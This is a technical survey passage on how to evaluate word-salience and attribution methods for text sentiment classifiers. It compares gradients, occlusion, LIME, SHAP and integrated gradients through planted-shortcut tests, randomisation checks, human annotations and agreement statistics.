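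LIME's results also depended on how it removed tokens. On SST-2 texts with a token in context, its precision for BERT was 0.88 when it replaced tokens with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it replaced them with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues attribute this difference to the fine-tuning data, which contained unknown-word tokens but no mask tokens. Deleting tokens was worse on average than either replacement.

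### What a planted token can prove

The original words of a text may also influence the prediction, since they agree with the planted label about half the time. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. The known answer specifies only which tokens matter, not how much each one in a pair should score. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so small differences between measures mean little.

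A planted token is also a much stronger and more consistent cue than a word like "dull", so the test is good evidence about whether a measure can find a decisive artefact in the training data, but weaker evidence about how well it ranks ordinary sentiment words.

Nobody appears to have tested the deviation score in this way. It couldn't detect a shortcut that depends on a pair of tokens, because "#0" would get almost the same score in an ordinary review, where the token means nothing, as in a text where the pair determines the label.

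The same approach works for newer networks. For example, Delaunay used it in 2026 on decision models with rules planted in their input, although the results concern KernelSHAP rather than the three simple measures.

### Retrained and untrained networks

Randomisation checks test whether scores are similar for two networks that do the same thing and different for a network that has learned nothing, so they don't require a correct score for each word. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports two such checks on BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, with data from SST-2, IMDB, financial news and short biographies.

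Each classifier consists of a pretrained encoder with new layers on top. For the first check, the researchers trained a second copy whose new layers started from different random values. The two copies gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the texts. For the second check, they reset the trained classifier's top layers to random values.

They then compared the highest-scoring 25% of tokens in texts that both networks classified the same way. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, here multiplied by 100. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset.

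| Measure | Two trained networks | Trained and reset network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

A similarity of 68 means that the two sets share about 81% of their tokens, and two random selections would have a similarity of only about 14. The paper still describes the similarity between trained networks as far from ideal. Agreement can be much lower on individual texts. In one SST-2 sentence, which both networks labelled positive, only "at" and "yarn" were among the top six tokens for both. The other four were "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie" for one network, and "heart", "suspense" and two fragments of "deftly" for the other.

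Two networks can give a text the same label for different reasons, so a salience measure may be faithful even if its scores differ between them. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) make this point in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* and compare the networks' internal activations instead of their labels. A consistent measure should give similar scores when the activations are similar. Occlusion was the most consistent measure for LSTMs on all three of their tasks, but no measure was best for every architecture.

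The more worrying result is that the gradient norm picks out the same tokens after the top layers have been reset. The design of the check makes this likely, however. The reset network keeps the trained network's entire encoder, including any layers that training had adjusted, while the second trained network has its own version of those layers. By the chain rule, the gradient for token $i$ is

$$g_i = J_i^\top v$$

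where $J_i$ is the derivative of the encoder's output with respect to the token's embedding, and $v$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to the encoder's output. Resetting the top layers changes only $v$, which is the same for every token. Tokens that strongly affect the encoder's output will therefore tend to have large gradients whatever the top layers have learned.

A high gradient norm may thus mean that a token matters to the encoder in general, not that the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence of sentiment. KernelSHAP distinguishes better between the trained and reset networks, partly because its scores can be positive or negative. If two networks react to the same tokens in opposite ways, their gradient norms are alike but their KernelSHAP scores differ. Occlusion scores can also be positive or negative and might behave similarly, but the paper didn't test them.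 The deviation score would fail this check, with a similarity of 100, because it depends only on the embeddings.

The researchers also ran a deletion test on the reset networks, measuring what share of the tokens they had to replace before the label changed. For BERT on SST-2, they had to replace an average of 49% of tokens in random order, 42% in order of the gradient norm and 26% in order of KernelSHAP scores. They count these better-than-random results as a failure of the measures. This seems too harsh, because a network with random top layers still reacts more to some tokens than to others, and a faithful measure should find those tokens. Success in a deletion test shows that a measure describes the network's behaviour, whether or not the network learned that behaviour from its training data.

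### Words that people marked

Human annotations provide a reference answer that doesn't depend on any network. Atanasova and colleagues used film reviews and tweets in which people had marked the words that expressed the sentiment. They trained five BERT models and five LSTMs, among others, and scored each word's salience for the correct label.

They measured agreement by average precision. At each marked word in the ranking, they calculated the share of words up to and including it that were marked, then averaged these shares. The table also shows the agreement for networks with random weights.

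| Network | Measure | Reviews, trained | Reviews, random weights | Tweets, trained | Tweets, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Occlusion | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.710 | 0.577 |
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.188 | 0.078 | 0.726 | 0.498 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.620 | 0.558 |
| LSTM | Occlusion | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.694 | 0.578 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.710 | 0.546 |
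| LSTM | Gradient times input | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.570 | 0.601 |

Random scores reach 0.079 on the reviews and 0.573 on the tweets. They differ because people marked about 7% of the words in a review and about half of those in a tweet, so values for the two datasets aren't comparable.

The gradient norm agrees best with people in every trained network in the table. For LSTMs on reviews, however, its agreement is practically the same with random weights, so its advantage over random scores there does not come from what the network learned. Those LSTMs were also poor classifiers, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of only 0.567, compared with 0.856 for BERT.

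Occlusion is barely better than random scores on the reviews. Redundancy is a likely reason, since a review averages 835 tokens, 56 of them marked.

Gradient times input also does badly, although an unsigned variant had the best agreement for BERT on both datasets. The variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding in each dimension and takes the L2 norm of the products instead of their sum. In the earlier example with the embedding (0.5, -1) and the gradient (2, 1), the products are 1 and -1, which have a sum of 0 and a norm of about 1.41. This cancelling of positive and negative products explains the signed version's poor results better than Atanasova and colleagues' suggestion that averaging over many dimensions smooths out differences. Averaging only divides the sum by a constant, which can't change the ranking.

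Such details are easily lost. In their results for plain gradients, averaging the derivatives gave nearly the same agreement as the L2 norm, presumably because the software took absolute values first. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) later used the mean gradient, citing this work. Their search for single-token shortcuts in SST-2 succeeded only 12% to 13% of the time.

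Agreement with people measures plausibility. Atanasova and colleagues accept that it doesn't necessarily show that the scores explain a model's predictions, but they expect it to make the scores easier for people to understand. They also found that a network's scores can do well in tests that mask high-scoring words without agreeing with people. In a review with a planted "#0", high agreement with annotators would count against a measure.

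### Weights from a simpler model

A linear classifier can also provide reference scores. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained a logistic regression that gives each word one fixed weight, and compared these weights with salience scores from an LSTM. They argue that people generally treat the weights of a sufficiently accurate regression as a gold standard for interpretation. On the two-class treebank, the regression was 83.2% accurate and the LSTM 87.2%. Their own method, contextual decomposition, splits the LSTM's output into the part due to a chosen word or phrase and the rest.

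| Measure | Correlation, treebank | Correlation, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

The first measure, which Murdoch and colleagues call "gradient", is the gradient of the output probability multiplied by the word's embedding. Using the probability may have lowered the measure's correlation with the regression weights. A word has the same regression weight in every review, but its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which varies with the network's confidence. A word can therefore score about twelve times as high at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.98, even if its effect on the logit is the same.

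This disadvantage was smaller for integrated gradients, because Murdoch and colleagues divided the method's scores in each review by their standard deviation. They describe this step only for integrated gradients, so part of its lead over gradient times input and occlusion may come from the rescaling.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* rejects the comparison altogether, because a regression on single words ignores order and context, which an LSTM can use. For example, "favorite" has a higher regression weight than 93% of words, but the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative. Murdoch and colleagues count it as an error when gradient times input or occlusion scores "favorite" as neutral or negative in this phrase. But the regression weight describes the word's usual sentiment, so a negative occlusion score would still be correct if removing "favorite" from the phrase made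 the LSTM's prediction less negative.

A correlation with regression weights can show that a measure captures the usual sentiment of words, but not that it explains the LSTM. The regression weights would correlate perfectly with themselves, and they are computed without any access to the LSTM. The comparison is least useful where the regression and the LSTM disagree, which is also where an explanation of the LSTM would be most interesting.

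Murdoch and colleagues also tested the same LSTM in a way that takes more account of context. They selected treebank reviews containing a long phrase whose human label was the opposite of the review's label, and checked whether each measure gave positive phrases higher scores than negative ones. On a scale from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients came last here, although it had been far ahead of gradient times input and occlusion in the comparison with regression weights.

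## What disagreement between measures shows and does not show

Comparing two salience measures' heatmaps for the same review does not reliably show whether either heatmap is right. People tend to conclude that at least one is wrong if they differ and to trust both if they match, but these conclusions rest on assumptions that often fail for sentiment models. The amount of disagreement also depends on the statistic researchers use to measure it.

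### How researchers measure agreement

The most common statistic is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of words:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $C$ is the number of word pairs both measures put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for reversed rankings and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Suppose one measure ranks the words of "I hate the movie" as "hate", "movie", "I", "the", and another ranks them as "hate", "I", "movie", "the". The measures agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, the correlation between the ranks, is 0.8 for the same two rankings, so a tau value can't be compared directly with a rho value.

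Every pair of words has the same weight in tau, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose two measures agree completely on the three important words of a 19-word sentence, while the other 16 words score so close to zero that their order is practically random. Of the 171 pairs, 120 consist of two unimportant words and add nothing to tau on average. The other 51 pairs each include an important word and agree, so tau is about 0.30. In a 179-word review with ten important words, the same perfect agreement about the important words gives a tau of 0.11.

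In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used several methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to make heatmaps of one treebank sentence. The heatmaps look similar, and almost all highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau between the methods is 0.01.

Signs can also lower tau, so a signed measure can appear unrelated to its own absolute value. Suppose a measure gives four words the scores 2, -3, 1 and 0. The tau between ranking the words by score and ranking them by absolute value is 0, because the word at -3 moves from last place to first.

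Comparing only the highest-scoring words removes most of the noise from unimportant ones. In the 19-word example, the same three words score highest on both measures. But researchers have to choose how many words to compare, and the overlap expected by chance depends on that number and on the length of the sentence. Two random selections of three words have 16% of their words in common on average in a 19-word sentence, and 75% in a four-word sentence. Jain and Wallace considered this alternative and pointed out that the number is difficult to choose and that correlating two sets that contain different words is a problem.

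### Gradients, leave-one-out and attention

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with older salience measures. They added an attention layer to a bidirectional LSTM. This layer gives each position a weight, and the network classifies the text from the weighted average of the LSTM's hidden vectors. They compared the weights with gradient scores and with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion that deletes one word at a time. The table shows average values of tau, and the ranges cover the two sentiment classes.

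| Comparison | Network | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients | Bidirectional LSTM | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Attention and leave-one-out | Bidirectional LSTM | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Attention and gradients | Averaging network | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Texts average 19 words on SST and 179 on IMDB. Two measures would produce a tau of 0.37 on a 179-word review if they agreed completely on about 37 words and ordered the rest at random. The agreement is weak, but it extends beyond a few sentiment words. At least 98% of the IMDB correlations were statistically significant, compared with 47% to 59% for the LSTM on SST. This difference is mostly due to text length, since a long review has enough words to make even a weak correlation significant.

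Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with attention on every dataset except SNLI, which is about whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over all datasets, the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between leave-one-out and attention, and about 0.25 higher than the one between gradients and attention. If these average gaps also held for film reviews, tau between gradients and leave-one-out would be roughly 0.5 to 0.65, and the two measures would put about 75% to 83% of word pairs in the same order.

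This agreement isn't surprising, because the "gradient" here is the absolute value of gradient times input, which is a linear estimate of the effect of replacing a word's vector with zeros. Both scores also use the predicted probability, and both are unsigned. Their agreement suggests that the linear estimate was reasonably good for these networks, but it isn't evidence that the gradient norm agrees with leave-one-out.

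Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower tau, but reply that such noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and it doesn't. This reply is only partly convincing, because two scores can rank even tiny effects in the same order when one approximates the other, whereas attention weights come from a different calculation. Their comparison with a simpler network, which processes each word separately and then averages, is better evidence. Its correlation between attention and leave-one-out was on average about 0.375 higher than the LSTM's, although the texts contained just as many irrelevant words. They suspect the correlation is lower in the LSTM because each hidden vector mixes information from many words.

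### A wider set of methods

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, repeated the comparison on an LSTM and on DistilBERT with five newer methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT scores words by how far a network's activations differ from those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate Shapley values using integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The researchers trained each network three times and applied the methods to 500 test texts per dataset. The table shows average tau for some of the pairs.

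| Pair of methods | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT and LIME | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

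Over all five datasets, three of which involve pairs of sentences, the average was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding each method's comparison with its own SHAP version. Poor accuracy can't explain the difference, because DistilBERT was slightly more accurate than the LSTM on both sentiment datasets.

The high values for the LSTM would make sense if that network were nearly linear on sentiment, since these methods give the same scores for a linear model. For DistilBERT, the baseline is probably part of the problem. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for methods that needed one, and in the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, integrated gradients did worse with that token than with zero vectors or mask tokens. Sampling error may also contribute. Grad-SHAP estimates an average of gradients from randomly chosen points, so it can differ from integrated gradients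 even when both estimate the same quantity.

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues named the conflict between explanation methods the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's group compared six methods on four tasks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. Measuring the overlap of top words instead didn't remove the disagreement, whether the number of words was fixed or depended on the length of the text. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite a finding by Krishna's group that 84% of practitioners encounter conflicting explanations.

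Elangovan and Ting also show that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion about models. They measured how much the heatmaps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed during fine-tuning. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps, with an overlap of 0.777 compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the most stable heatmaps, with an overlap of 0.690 compared with 0.643 for InceptionV3. The experiment used images, but the same risk applies when researchers use one type of heatmap to decide which sentiment network focuses best, as Li and colleagues did in 2015.

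None of these comparisons includes the deviation score, and the five methods Neely and colleagues tested don't include the gradient norm or single-word occlusion. The comparisons show that disagreement is common, but not which measure is wrong, or whether any of them is.

### Does disagreement mean that one score is wrong?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Both scores measure how much a word contributes to the prediction.
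2. A word has one true contribution to a prediction.
3. The two scores differ.

If all three are true, at least one score must be wrong.

Of the three original measures, only occlusion measures a word's contribution. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, and the deviation score measures distinctiveness. In the four-word linear model, occlusion ranked "hate" first and the deviation score ranked "movie" first, and both rankings were correct for what each score measures.

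The premise is more plausible for occlusion and gradient times input, which both concern the effect of a word's presence. Even for these measures, a word may not have a single true contribution. Suppose a review's score for "negative" is 2 if it contains "dull", "boring" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a second review, "good" alone gives a score of 2 for "positive", "not" alone gives 0, and "not good" gives -1. The table compares three ways to calculate a word's contribution. The average in the last column is the Shapley value.

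| Text | Word | Removed from the full text | Added to an empty text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull, boring" | dull | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "not good" | good | -1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "not good" | not | -3 | 0 | -1.5 |

The contribution of "dull" can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on whether "boring" is already there, because the two words are redundant. Negation can reverse the sign of a contribution, so that "good" counts toward "positive" unless "not" is present, in which case it counts against it. All of these numbers describe the same model correctly, even though they differ.

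The Shapley value can serve as a word's one true contribution only for people who accept its axioms, and even they must choose how to represent a missing word. Sarpong and Commey describe two options, which are to replace missing features with reference values or to average over the values that are likely given the remaining features. They cite a result that, for strongly correlated features, the resulting Shapley values can differ by an arbitrary factor. Words in a review are often correlated, so a paper that reports "the Shapley value" of "dull" without stating this choice hasn't specified a single number. Neely and colleagues suggest that a ranking of words captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so there may be many equally faithful rankings.

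The argument works when both scores estimate the same well-defined quantity. For example, that quantity may be how much the logit would change if a zero vector replaced the vector for "hate". Rerunning the model with that replacement gives the exact answer. If gradient times input gives a different number, it is wrong as an estimate of that effect, even though the gradient itself is correct. The third premise also needs care, because a tau near 0 can come from differences in how the measures rank unimportant words, as it did in the heatmaps that highlighted "technically".

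### Does agreement mean that both scores are right?

The opposite argument is that agreement between measures is evidence of their reliability. On this view, different measures tend to make different errors, so two of them are unlikely to produce the same ranking unless both are right.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when the measures are not independent. In a saturated network, the gradient norm and gradient times input can both be close to zero for the word that decides the prediction, because both use the same small derivative. Measures can also agree about a quantity other than the one the reader cares about.

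Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared agreement between methods with the results of intervening in a model. They used SST-2 sentences and GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They scored internal features instead of words. The 32,768 features came from one layer of GPT-2 through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few active features.

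Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from these features. They scored each feature by how much it contributed to a probe's output, using SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input that measures each feature relative to its average. For the causal test, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

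For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 over 116 features. They correlated much less with the measured effects.

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | -0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | -0.05 |
| Gradient times difference from the average | 0.20 | -0.03 |

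Only the two values of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The methods gave some information about which features mattered, but none about the direction of their effects.

For a linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so their perfect correlation adds no evidence. They had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and -0.05 with the direction of the effects, compared with 0.41 on direction for the probe's raw weights. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of the eight tests for this probe were significant, but three of those are the same result counted once for each identical method.

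They also edited sentences so that the cause of the change in sentiment was known, then checked whether the scores could identify the features whose activations had changed. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect identification. The three identical methods reached 0.792 when the edit added a sentiment clause to the end of a neutral sentence, but only 0.509, close to chance, when it deleted a sentiment word. These methods agreed perfectly in both cases, so their agreement did not show whether they were useful.

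Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position is another possible reason, because they computed the scores at the last token. An added clause is right next to that token, while a deleted word may be far from it.

However, the study doesn't show that the methods were wrong about the probes. The scores explain a probe's output, whereas the causal test measures GPT-2's choice between two words. A feature can help a probe recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 barely uses it to predict "wonderful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because they wanted to test claims about the language model itself. The scores also measure features relative to an average activation, while the intervention adds a fixed amount to each feature.

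The study's conclusion that agreement between methods "is not evidence of causal faithfulness" is slightly too strong, because agreement between independent measures of the same output could still be evidence of faithfulness. The study shows that agreement doesn't guarantee faithfulness, especially when the methods share a target that differs from the behaviour of interest.

This also limits the use of agreement to evaluate new measures. Jain and Wallace didn't regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, but thought consistently poor agreement with several measures should make people cautious about attention. Neely and colleagues object to any evaluation by agreement, because it assumes an ideal ranking that nobody has observed. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests instead. In 2022 they also recommended asking people whether explanations match their intuition, which helps judge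 plausibility but can't establish faithfulness.

### Biases, sampling error and averaging

Some disagreements may arise because a method favours certain words or positions whatever the text contains, rather than because the measures are meant to capture different things. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such biases by fine-tuning BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third arranged 20 different punctuation marks in random order.

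No position carried any information about the labels, so each should receive the highest score about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the actual distribution was from this even one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value in the table combines ten training runs.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, stops and commas | BERT, punctuation | ModernBERT, words | ModernBERT, stops and commas | ModernBERT, punctuation |
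|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias of all six methods in five of the six columns. It also had the strongest preference for particular tokens in three of the six cases. In ModernBERT trained on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. If a measure favours the start in a sentiment model, it will disagree with other measures about the first word of many reviews, even when that word is "the".

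The gradient may not be wrong in these cases. A network trained on random labels still computes some function, and its output may be most sensitive to the first token. Other methods might not show this because they measure responses to larger changes. Kamp and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the methods because different methods give different results for the same network, but this can happen without any of them being wrong.

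They also found that the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was always the most biased. This gives less support for distrusting outliers than it seems to, because the result is partly built into the calculation. If most methods choose positions fairly evenly, a method far from an even distribution will also be far from the other methods.

The biases were smaller when the networks had learned a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise statements about causes, using three-sentence texts in all six possible orders. The distances from an even distribution over the three positions were often close to zero, though BERT slightly favoured the last sentence. For positive texts in ModernBERT, the distances ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP. One could test sentiment models in the same way, by joining three positive sentences,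 changing their order and checking whether the top word stays in the same sentence or the same place.

Methods based on random samples can also disagree by chance. LIME and Grad-SHAP may rank words differently when rerun with other samples, especially on long reviews, where there are more words to score. Averaging over many texts can cause further disagreement. In the GPT-2 study, SHAP scores averaged over sentences ranked active features differently from scores for single sentences. For the probe with a hidden layer, the averaged scores correlated more strongly with the size of the effect of removing a feature (0.37 against 0.08), but the single-sentence scores did better on the direction of that effect (0.09 against -0.44). A word's average salience in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to its role in one review.

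### When a comparison is informative

Sarpong and Commey propose that disagreement is informative only when methods match in their output, their baseline and the way they change the input. For methods that average gradients along a path, the path should match too. They suggest four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or word pieces.
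2. Compare their baselines and their rules for representing missing words.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a more expensive run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the previous steps reveal no other explanation.

By this standard, most comparisons between the gradient norm, occlusion and the deviation score aren't informative. The gradient norm has no baseline, and the deviation score doesn't explain an output. Even Jain and Wallace's comparison of gradients with leave-one-out fails at the second step, because the gradient score corresponds to a zero-vector baseline, while leave-one-out deletes the word.

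The proposal is sensible for anyone who wants to claim that a method is wrong. It is too strict as a general rule, because a disagreement can also reveal something about the network. If two methods differ in only one known way, their disagreement shows that this difference matters. For example, gradient times input and occlusion by a zero vector, applied to the same output with the same baseline, disagree only if the network is nonlinear between the word's embedding and zero. Occlusion and the Shapley value, again with the same output and baseline, disagree only if words interact, as "dull" and "boring" do. The most useful comparisons therefore change one choice at a time, and they require researchers to report those choices.

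### What the impossibility theorems add

Even when the methods are matched, their scores may not answer a particular question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing when people use them to infer a model's behaviour. The theorems apply to moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, and cover tasks such as describing how a model behaves near an input and identifying features it shouldn't rely on.

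A case with one word illustrates the problem. Let $z$ be the strength of the word, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and compare two models:

$$f_1(z) = z, \qquad f_2(z) = 4z - 3z^2$$

A complete method's scores must add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the word a score of 1 in both models. But near the input, the first model has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of -2, so making the word slightly stronger raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

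Running the models again at $z = 1.1$ gives outputs of 1.1 and 0.77, which settles the question. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. The best way for an analyst to find out whether a review would still count as negative with "dislike" in place of "hate" is to make that change and rerun the model.

Sarpong and Commey take the theorems to show that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but the theorems are more directly about what people can infer from scores. In the one-word case, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree perfectly, but neither shows the direction of the local effect. The theorems are another reason not to treat agreement as proof of reliability.

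They don't directly cover the three original measures, because the gradient norm, single-word occlusion and the deviation score aren't complete in general. Each of these measures has failures of its own, so this doesn't make them safer. But occlusion works by repeatedly evaluating the model, so it does measure one precisely defined effect, which is how the output changes when a particular word is removed in a particular way.

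### A guide to common patterns

The table lists likely causes of common patterns and a check for each. The diagnoses are inferences from the definitions and examples, not established findings, and no study appears to have measured how often they are correct. Several causes can occur together.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High deviation score, almost no occlusion effect | The word is unusual in a way the model ignores, such as its topic or frequency, or another word does the same work | Multiply the gradient by the word's displacement from the average, then remove the word together with other sentiment words |
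| Low deviation score, large occlusion effect | The word acts through its neighbours, like "not", or similar sentiment words have pulled the average towards it | Measure the distance from the average of the whole vocabulary, and repeat occlusion with different neighbouring words |
| Low gradient norm, large occlusion effect | Saturation, or a strange input created by the removal | Use the logit, average the gradient between the baseline and the word, and try another way of removing the word |
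| High gradient norm, almost no occlusion effect | The output is sensitive in a direction that removal doesn't test, or the baseline happens to give a similar output | Replace the word with several real words and compare the outputs |
| Opposite signs for gradient times input and occlusion | Strong curvature, or different outputs or baselines | Match the output and baseline, then move the word's vector towards the baseline in small steps |
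| Almost no occlusion effect for any word in a confident prediction | Redundancy, or a saturated probability | Use the logit and remove words in pairs or larger groups |
| One measure often ranks the first or last word highest | Position bias in the measure, or real sensitivity to that position in the model | Change the order of the sentences, and replace the word at that position |
| All measures rank the same word highest | The model relies on the word, or the measures share an error | Replace the word in many reviews and record how the output changes |
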